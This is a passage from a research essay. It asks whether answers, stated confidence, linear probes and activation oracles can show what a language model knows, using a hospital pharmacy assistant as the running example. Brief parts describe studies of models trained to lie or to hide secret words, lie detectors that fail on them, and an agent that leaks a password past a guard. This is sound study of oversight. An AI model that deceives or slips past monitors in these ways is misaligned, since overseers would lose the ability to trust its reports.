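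Other actions may escape the guard altogether. Barke and Murali describe an agent that follows a rule about reading and answering emails but leaks a password between the two steps. The guard misses the leak because its record has no category for leaking passwords. The pharmacy guard controls only formal approvals, so it would not stop the assistant from telling the doctor in a chat message that the two drugs are fine together, and the doctor might act on that.

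A model can also fail to use a fact that is on record. Without the guard, and without reasoning before each reply, Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of projects when it had only the conversation and 55% when it also received an accurate checklist at every turn. In one case the model wrote that the checklist marked a step as done, then booked the step again. Explicit instructions about what to do next raised success to 84%. Stronger models need less help. DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning before each reply, succeeded in all 32 of its projects with only the conversation and a clear statement of the rule. With so few projects, though, its true failure rate could be as high as about 9%.

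Whether this gap matters to the pharmacy depends on what the guard reads. If the entry is a code such as "safe" or "interacts", the guard can read it directly and block a forbidden approval even when the assistant has misread the code. If the entry shows only that the assistant opened a leaflet, the guard cannot block an approval that rests on a misreading. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may still misinterpret the evidence that ECLoop makes it collect.

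The two leaflets about the enzyme may both be on file and together imply that the drugs interact, but the record has no entry for the interaction until someone combines them. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, observe that evidence may be available in a form that hides what matters, and that an agent may then need to reorganise it instead of searching for more. If the assistant combines the leaflets and enters the conclusion, that entry depends on the assistant's reasoning. If nobody does, the record contains the evidence of an interaction but the guard cannot act on it.

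### Forced lookup

So far, this view handles fact (a), the absence of a recorded allergy, better than fact (b), for which the record may have no entry. The usual reply is to require a lookup each time, however confident the assistant is. *Reason Less, Verify More* describes a 2026 system that intercepts every tool call proposed in a simulated airline setting. One of its gates is called "must_read_before_write". If a gate rejects a call, the call never runs and the data stay unchanged.

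The pharmacy's guard would need to distinguish a missing fact from an unfavourable one. *SecureGARD* (2026) classifies a proposed action as "forbidden" if it exceeds the agent's authority, "waiting" if a required fact is not yet established, and "ready" otherwise. A fact enters its record only after the system has verified it in an observation. *OntoAct* (2026) similarly treats missing readings as unknown. It requires a confirmed hypothesis for some actions, but not for making observations. If a guard also blocked lookups until the facts were known, the agent would be unable to proceed.

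When the assistant proposes to approve the prescription, the guard finds no entry for the two drugs and holds the approval. The assistant queries the interaction database, and the software enters the result with its date and source. If the entry reads "safe", the guard permits the approval. Otherwise, the prescription goes to the pharmacist.

This puts fact (b) on record, but only because the database contains it. The assistant's training contributes nothing to the entry, though it may help the assistant recognise a brand name or notice that a herbal remedy in the doctor's note also needs checking. The hospital must word the entry carefully, because "no interaction listed" is a weaker claim than "no interaction".

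Liu and colleagues use a standard rule from decision theory: an agent should gather more evidence if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the resources needed to gather it. Suppose the hospital considers a dangerous approval as bad as losing 10,000 minutes of staff time, and a lookup would always catch the error. If the assistant would otherwise make this error once in 1,000 approvals, each lookup saves 10 minutes on average. If the error rate is one in 100,000, it saves six seconds. The time a lookup takes depends on where the answer comes from, but a database query takes very little, so it is probably worthwhile in either case.

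Building and maintaining the database is more expensive. A pharmacy with 2,000 drugs has 1,999,000 possible pairs, and many of them will have no reliable entry. Suppose the database covers 90% of the pairs that come up in practice, and a patient who takes five medicines is prescribed a sixth. If gaps occur independently, the database will cover all five new combinations only about 59% of the time. The other 41% of such prescriptions would go to the pharmacist, who would need minutes for each lookup.

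During training, the assistant may have learned the answers for many of the missing pairs. The hospital could have the software ask the assistant about a missing pair and enter its answer in the record, labelled as the assistant's. The guard could then check that the assistant had answered "safe", but it could not independently verify that the answer was right.

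## Whether answers to questions show what a model knows

A guard that relies on the assistant's own answers is only as reliable as those answers. A false "Yes" to fact (b) can harm a patient. If the assistant says "I don't know" about a pair it learned about in training, the pharmacist loses a few minutes.

Every current language model gives some wrong answers, so the designer has to find out how often a model is wrong, on which questions, and whether asking differently would reveal the error.

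### The same question in different words

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, had a model reword each one, and discarded any rewording that changed the meaning. They set 13 models to always pick the most probable output, so that only the wording could change a model's answer.

Rewording the questions hardly changed average accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording and 38.4% when each question was scored by its most common verdict across all wordings. But the original verdict differed from the most common one for 13.9% of the questions, with gains and losses cancelling out, and 29.7% received at least two different verdicts out of "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Larger models and models that reasoned before answering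 were more consistent, but none of the models tested, the newest of which were from 2025, was fully consistent. An earlier study, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), similarly found that 15–30% of benchmark questions got more than one answer across paraphrases.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no significant effect of phrasing in any of 104 statistical comparisons. However, it compared the distribution of scores under one style of phrasing with that under another, which can miss changes that cancel out.

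For the pharmacy, a switch from "correct" to "not attempted" only leads to a referral, while a switch from "correct" to "incorrect" can produce a false "Yes". The 29.7% includes both kinds of switch. Consistency is also not good in itself. On SimpleQA, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had a mismatch rate of only 2.6%, mostly because it declined to answer about 95% of the questions.

A designer can use this instability by asking about each pair in five wordings and counting a "Yes" only if all five answers agree. This turns unstable answers into "?", but it doesn't catch an error that the model repeats in every wording. Faghih and colleagues used paraphrases for a different purpose. They had each model reword the question and then answer with the rewordings in view, which produced more correct answers in six of seven models. But Qwen3 8B went from 2.7% correct and 48.3% wrong to 4.0% correct and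 76.3% wrong, because it attempted many questions it had previously declined. Under a prohibition, the added wrong answers far outweigh the added correct ones.

### Recall in the other direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot answer when asked what B is. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the names does not always give a valid inference, so a fair test has to use the proper inverse relation. Drug interactions are an easy case, because if A interacts with B, then B interacts with A. But the training text may mention the interaction only in articles about A, while a doctor asks about B.

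Calderon and colleagues measured how much of the reversal curse remains. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and first checked whether a model could complete the original passage, which they took as evidence that its parameters encode the fact. They then asked about each fact in both directions, repeating each question eight times. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. In multiple-choice form, where the model only had to recognise the answer, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones.

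A model's failure to recall "B is A" after learning "A is B" appears to come from the order in which training text presents the fact. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that showing a model both orders largely removes the problem. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, used a special data recipe to raise a one-billion-parameter model from near zero to 50% on reversal tasks. However, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found signs that models trained with two such fixes store the two directions as separate entries rather than as one two-way fact. A correct answer to a question that starts from A is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer correctly when the question starts from B.

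The pharmacy can avoid most of this by naming both drugs in its question. "Do A and B interact?" resembles a recognition task, while "Which drugs interact with B?" requires the assistant to recall A.

A more serious finding is how often models failed to recall facts in either direction. The strongest models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about 26–34% of all facts, and even with reasoning they failed on 11–12%. They failed most often on facts from rarely visited pages. Calderon and colleagues had instructed the models to give only an answer, and fewer than 5% of responses were partial, evasive or missing, so most failures of recall produced wrong answers instead of "I don't know". They were therefore not mere incompleteness, which would be safe under a prohibition. An assistant that fails to recall a warning about two drugs may well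 say that they do not interact, which is a false "Yes" to fact (b).

### Consequences without written reasoning

The two leaflets about the enzyme pose another problem because the assistant has to combine two facts to infer the interaction. Researchers test this ability with two-hop questions, such as "Who is the head of state of the country this person is a citizen of?" According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), Press and colleagues showed in 2023 that models often fail such questions even when they can answer each part.

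The results depend heavily on whether the model may write out its reasoning. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested models trained on invented facts, so that no model could have seen the combined answer before. The models did well on single facts, and also on two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, when they reasoned in writing. When they had to answer two-hop questions at once, they did no better than chance. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, tested real facts and excluded questions where the first and last items might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the middle step was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

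Newer models are much better at combining facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to someone's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best when the prompt ended with meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave them more computation before answering. Gemini 3 Pro's interface does not let users switch reasoning off, so there is a small chance that some of its answers involved hidden reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports a further large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol.

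Models reason less reliably from facts that a developer adds later than from facts learned in their original training. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters additional training on altered facts, such as a person's new citizenship. The models could state the new fact 97–100% of the time, but they correctly answered two-hop questions that depended on it only about 30% of the time, compared with 51–55% for facts from their original training. Often they answered as if the old fact still held. A different training method, which made the new fact available at the stage of the computation where the model retrieves it, raised the figure to 62–71%. These results are for small models answering without written reasoning. Still, a hospital's assistant trained on a new safety bulletin could repeat the bulletin perfectly while giving advice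 based on the old information.

None of these failures shows that a model lacks algorithmic knowledge of the separate facts, because X, unlike K, need not extend to consequences. If the assistant returns "Yes" for each leaflet and "?" for the interaction, its algorithm is still sound. Returning "No" for the interaction would make it unsound, because K(the drugs interact) holds once the assistant has both leaflets. Answering that the drugs are safe together would also make it unsound, because that is a false "Yes".

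The failures do matter when a rule tests the derived fact. The duty to warn the doctor depends on a "Yes" about the interaction, so a "Yes" about each leaflet does not trigger it. The designer can let the assistant reason in writing before the test applies, or put the premises in the input record. When Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 lookup tables for each step and repeated them in the prompt, the model combined two or three steps without error, though this required little more than matching text.

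### Stated confidence

Even if a model cannot avoid errors, its stated confidence could indicate when one is likely. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a 2022 report by Kadavath and colleagues that models can often estimate the probability that their answers are correct. It also cites later work by Freedman and Toni suggesting that the probabilities models report break basic laws of probability. Stated confidence is especially uninformative in small models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

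For stronger models, the best recent data come from ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private. Some called for mathematics or spatial reasoning, some for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and stated a probability that it was right. The score was the average squared error, known as the Brier score:

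B = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated probability and yᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while a right one adds 0.01. Guessing at random among the four options and saying "25%" each time gives 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard setting. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

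The comparison with the volunteer favors Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. The model was right 82.7% of the time. Stating 82.7% confidence for every question would have scored 0.143, so varying its confidence improved its score by 0.04. The volunteer was right only 70.5% of the time, and the same calculation gives 0.208, an improvement of about 0.10. This one person seems to have been considerably better than the model at telling right answers from wrong ones.

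Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident also matters. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, which would produce unnecessary "?" results if the hospital required, say, 95% confidence. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial questions and book quotations, which would produce false "Yes" results. A hospital could reasonably use stated confidence to filter answers from a model like Opus, but should ignore the confidence stated by a model like Flash-Lite. It also cannot assume that a newer model is better, since Flash-Lite was among the most recent Google models in the test. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence they state, so the problem may lie partly in how they report confidence.

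### A rule that contains the word "know"

The assistant has to interpret the word "know" if the hospital writes "approve only if you know that the drugs do not interact" in the assistant's instructions, but not if the hospital's software sends the assistant the question and applies the rule itself.

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, tested whether 15 models could distinguish between belief, knowledge and fact. The models did not reliably apply the rule that nobody can know a falsehood. They also often answered no to questions of the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?" when p was false, although the right answer is always yes.

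The later journal version covered 24 models. According to a press release about it, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, only slightly better than the 38.6% for older models. When the belief belonged to someone other than the user, the gap was only 1.6% for the newer models, compared with 15.5% for the older ones.

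This is probably not a failure to grasp the concept. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the first-person test with ten open models and 18 expressions. The accuracy gap between true and false claims ranged from 50 points for "I vaguely remember" to −14 for "I seriously doubt". In many written chains of reasoning, the models checked whether the claim was true instead of whether the user believed it. For "believe" and similar verbs, telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%.

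The pharmacy assistant could make the same mistake with a doctor's note that reads "I believe these are safe together". It is less clear whether it would misapply a rule about its own knowledge. To find out whether it knows that the drugs are safe, the assistant more or less has to consider whether they are, so it is right to check the fact. It goes wrong if the check is inconclusive and it settles on the more likely answer anyway. The 18 expressions do not include "know", and Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models.

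Rules about what other agents know are harder. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) used variants of a classic puzzle in *Beyond Memorization*. In its simplest form, two children can see each other's forehead but not their own, and their father announces that at least one forehead is muddy. A child who sees a clean forehead knows at once that her own is muddy. If neither child can tell at first, each can then conclude that both are muddy.

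Gabay and colleagues used 1,400 puzzles, each with ten participants, including the model. In half of the puzzles, everyone could see everyone else. In the other half, each participant saw only a random selection of the others, so the model had to keep track of who could have concluded what. Some puzzles used the familiar stories, and others used new ones, such as gymnasts waiting to hear who had reached a final. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and answering "Yes" or "No" at random would give about 0.5.

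| Model | Familiar story, full view | New story, full view | Familiar story, partial view | New story, partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The new stories made little difference as long as everyone could see everyone else, but every model scored lower when views were partial. Since the correct answer was always "Yes" or "No", a score well below 0.5 suggests that a model often answered "I don't know", which would be incompleteness rather than unsoundness. The model could also have got the answers backwards, but that seems less likely.

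Five other models did so badly on the easy version that Gabay and colleagues left them out of the main analysis. One was Claude Opus 4.6, which got 46% right. The researchers prompted the models to answer first and explain afterwards, so a model that didn't reason privately had to answer at once, and the result may be a poor measure of what Opus 4.6 can do when it reasons first. Models from late 2026 might also do much better. The pharmacy rule doesn't require a model to judge what another agent knows, but for now a designer should be wary of giving a model a rule such as "commit to the plan only if you know that the other agent knows it" and trusting it to work out whether the condition holds.

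### Questions a designer could rely on

The safest questions are about text in the input record. An ordinary program can check the answers to many of these, such as whether the chart lists an allergy. For facts stored in the parameters, the evidence suggests that answers are more reliable when the fact is widely documented, a question about a drug interaction names both drugs, and a strong model has time to reason. Even then, errors are not rare. With reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro could reliably answer questions about roughly 96% of the facts it had encoded from popular Wikipedia pages and about 83% of those from unpopular ones.

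Letting a model decline questions does not necessarily make its remaining answers accurate. In one of the SimpleQA tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 declined 10.6% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 53.6%, but about 55% of the answers each model gave were wrong. For obscure facts, the hospital would have many unanswered questions and little improvement in reliability.

None of these studies tested drug pairs, so the hospital would need its own figures. The evidence weights from earlier show how good they must be. Suppose again that one pair in ten interacts and that the hospital requires a 99% probability of safety. Let α be the share of safe pairs that the assistant calls safe, and β the share of dangerous pairs that it calls safe. The requirement then comes to

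β ≤ α/11.

If the assistant recognises 90% of safe pairs, it must call no more than about 8% of dangerous pairs safe. To be 95% confident that it meets this limit, the hospital could test it on 36 randomly chosen dangerous pairs and require that it call none of them safe. The hospital would have to test well-documented and obscure pairs separately, and repeat both tests after each change of model. The assistant would refer about 19% of prescriptions involving a single new pair to the pharmacist, roughly half of them unnecessarily. Requiring agreement across five wordings would presumably reduce the share of dangerous pairs it calls safe, but if this also cut the share of safe pairs it recognises to 70%, referrals would rise to about 37%.

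The hospital can use the same answers to meet the duty if it sets the software to warn the doctor by default, unless the assistant clearly answers "safe". At an α of 90%, the software would give a needless warning for about one safe pair in ten.

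## Whether internal activations show what a model knows

When a model answers that a dangerous pair of drugs is safe, it may still have computed the correct answer at an intermediate step. If so, a hospital could read that answer from the model's activations, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained on them.

### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for drug interactions, a researcher collects statements that she can label true or false, such as "drug A interacts with drug B". She runs each one through the model and copies the activations at one layer, or stage of the computation. She usually takes them from the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. She then fits a weighted sum of these numbers that comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. In the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use in *Testing the Limits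 of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the reading is

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

where h is the list of activations, μ is their average over the training statements and w is the list of fitted weights. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model's own parameters don't change.

Suppose a model had only two activations per statement, with μ = (2, 1) and w = (1.5, −0.5). A new statement with activations (4, 1) differs from the average by (2, 0), so the weighted sum is 3 and the reading is about 0.95. A statement with activations (1, 2) gives a sum of −2 and a reading of about 0.12. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 4,096 activations at each of its 32 layers. With that many, a probe can easily fit its training statements for the wrong reason, so researchers test it on statements left out of its training.

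Studies of probes usually report the AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a random true statement a higher reading than a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. The AUC does not depend on any cut-off, but a knowledge algorithm needs one. For example, the designer could count readings above 0.95 as "Yes" and everything else as "?".

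### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

The most careful case that models know more than they say comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge relative to a scoring method, which is any way of using the model to give each candidate answer a number. To measure how well a model knows a fact, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one, and compute

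ranking score = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs.

They call this score K, but it is unrelated to the operator K. The full definition also averages over every phrasing of the question, although their experiments used one phrasing per question.

An external score uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to output tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model, when shown the answer, calls it correct. An internal score may also use the model's activations. Their internal score was a linear probe on the activations produced when the model processes the question and answer together. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks answers more accurately than every external score.

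One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
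| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight correct-incorrect pairs. "Volvo" ranks above three incorrect answers by probability of generation and "Volvo Buses" comes last, so the ranking score is 3/8. Adjusting for length lowers it to 2/8. With P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three incorrect answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" ranks above two, which gives 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly.

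Even so, the probe gave its top answer a reading of only 0.465, so a guard with a cut-off of 0.5 would have accepted none of the six. The ranking score measures whether the model's activations distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but a designer who needs a "Yes" to a single statement must still find a cut-off that works across questions.

The full experiment tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had a different model grade them, and added the reference answer if the model had not produced it. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, using one right and one wrong answer to each. If they had used whatever answers the model gave, the probe might have learned to detect whether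 the model knew the answer at all, which does not help to choose between two answers to the same question.

The probe beat the best external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that differences in training or architecture may explain the range, but did not test this. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

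For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it. Also excluding cases where the model gave the right answer in other words lowers the figure to 7.2%. This fits the finding by Calderon and colleagues that strong models encode many facts they fail to recall. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a way to look for such facts without a probe, by supplying the first token of the right answer and comparing the result with what follows equally likely wrong beginnings.

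For the framework, this means an internal reading can come closer to completeness than a question can, because it can return "Yes" for facts that the model would otherwise get wrong or decline to answer. The pharmacy would probably gain less than the 9% suggests, because "Do A and B interact?" has only two possible answers and the assistant doesn't have to come up with either. The fair comparison is therefore with P(True), which did much better than generation.

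### What the output already contains

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most hidden knowledge is not very hidden. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions to check against stated premises, half of them valid and half with one detail altered. The model answered "YES" every time and so scored 50%, while a linear probe on its activations, trained on proofs of other shapes, had an AUC of 0.964.

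But the model's output probabilities already contained most of this information. The model always answered "YES" because it always scored "YES" above "NO", but the gap between the two scores was usually larger for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy to 81% without using the activations, by subtracting from each gap a fixed number they had fitted on other proofs. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output scores.

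This does not explain away the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because a shifted cut-off leaves the order of the answers unchanged, and the ranking scores in that study depend only on the order. The tasks also differ, since the premises in the logic puzzles are in the input record, while facts about record labels are in the parameters, as fact (b) is. The hospital should still try the output probabilities first, because they are easier to get and may be enough.

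Villuri and colleagues also had models write conclusions in their own words. In that test, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness about as well as the probes or better. The probes might therefore have been detecting little more than unfinished sentences. This concern applies less to the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their candidate answers were mostly bare names.

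A probe may also pick up how hard a question is. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that read a different model's activations usually did about as well as probes that read the model's own. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, probes that read the model's own activations did about 5% better for factual questions and no better for mathematics.

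So a probe of this kind mostly identifies which drug pairs are obscure, which the hospital could learn by counting publications. But question difficulty cannot explain Gekhman and colleagues' answer rankings, because it is the same for every answer to a given question.

### Properties that coincide with truth

The first serious doubts about truth probes date from 2023. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on true and false statements about some topics and found that they worked on others. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and got accuracies between 69% and 97% on topics left out of training. They then tested negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For scientific facts, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Retraining the probes on the unnegated facts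 and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

A probe that had learned to detect truth would not fail in this way. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe might have learned instead, such as "true and contains no negation", "commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community". These are hard to rule out because researchers can only train probes on statements they are sure are true or false, and these properties nearly coincide with truth on such statements.

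The hospital has the same problem. It would label its training pairs from the medical literature, so "the literature reports that A and B are safe together" and "A and B are safe together" would always get the same label, and a probe could learn either one. The two statements differ in truth value only when the literature is wrong, as in the fifth run of the earlier example, and soundness depends on those cases.

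Accurate readings also may not reflect the model's own judgments. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a person whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The person can make good forecasts by predicting the opposite of what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts. Similarly, a probe can extract a correct answer from activations even when that answer does not affect the model's behaviour. For this reason, they later included whether the model uses the information among their standards for belief.

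Another approach tried to do without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which gives the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". It then trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that are consistent and confident, by minimising

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

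The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is zero if one of them is 0. The hope was that few properties other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can bring both terms to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the first drug's name begins with a vowel, and p⁺ to 0 and p⁻ to 1 when it does not. Both terms would then be zero for every question, although the probe would have learned nothing about pharmacology.

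They also showed that this happens in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Many of the probes learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. When the prompt instead described someone named Alice as an expert and gave her opinion of each review, the probes learned Alice's opinion. A doctor's note saying that two drugs are fine to take together could mislead a probe in the same way. Levinstein and Herrmann got accuracies of only 50–57% with the method, mostly because their probes had learned which sentences contained a negation.

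### Transfer to new kinds of statement

Later work found that how well probes handle negation depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on negated versions. At layers 4 to 10 the AUC was close to 0, meaning the probes almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. From the middle layers onwards, probes handled negation well. Choosing a better layer therefore solves part of the problem, but layer choice cannot fully explain the 2023 failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers.

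Probes trained on single facts also worked less well when checking a statement took several steps, such as counting how many cities on a list are in Germany. So the hospital can expect a less reliable reading for an interaction that can be worked out only by combining two leaflets than for one that every textbook mentions.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published probes with classifiers given only the wording of the statements. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers, using both "larger than" and "smaller than", transferred well to statements about Spanish vocabulary, with 97% accuracy against 49% for the wording alone. But probes trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" were 55% accurate for a model with 70 billion parameters and 7% accurate for one with 13 billion, which means that the smaller model's probe nearly always gave the opposite of the right verdict. "Interacts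 with" and "is safe with" are also opposites, so a hospital that trained its probe on one and applied it to the other could approve dangerous drug pairs.

In the broadest study of transfer, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. They failed almost completely, with an AUC of about 0.55, when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe could fail the same way in the pharmacy, where a confident doctor could easily put the assistant in that position. However, a probe trained on all the kinds together, including such cases, did well on all of them, so the activations did contain the information. The hospital would have to include prescriptions with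 confident notes in the probe's training data.

Some failures lie in the activations themselves. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them. True and false statements became harder to tell apart, even with new probes trained on each altered set. In their main comparison, P(True) deteriorated faster than the probes did, which is a point in favour of internal readings. The pharmacy can avoid much of this problem by having its software put every pair of drugs into the same sentence before taking a reading.

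Probes are less useful against errors that the model has learned as facts. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that when a wrong answer came from a strong association learned in training, the activations largely overlapped with those for correct answers. They conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or false. If the training text falsely reported that two drugs are safe together, a probe would probably give the same reading as for a pair that really is safe.

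*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning indicated they believed. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A judge that read the written reasoning did best, with 82% accuracy, partly because Cooney's selection favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

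In the framework's terms, all these studies measure error rates on particular kinds of statement, in particular wordings and situations. Like benchmark scores, these rates cannot establish soundness.

### Descriptions of activations in words

A probe answers only the question its makers trained it on. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer any question about another model's activations in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one from a copy of the model under study. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?". At each placeholder, they add an activation v from the original model to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same size:

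h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The oracle learns from about a million examples, in which it answers questions about the instructions the original model received, classifies statements, or predicts the text before or after the activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models with secrets. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On three of four such tests, their best oracles matched or beat all earlier methods. These results matter here because the secrets were in the parameters, not in the text that the models were processing.

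An oracle's answer about two drugs would be harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that text. An oracle made from the pharmacy assistant has nearly the same parameters, and so nearly the same knowledge of pharmacology. If it recovers the two drug names and then answers the question itself, the hospital learns little more than it would by asking the assistant.

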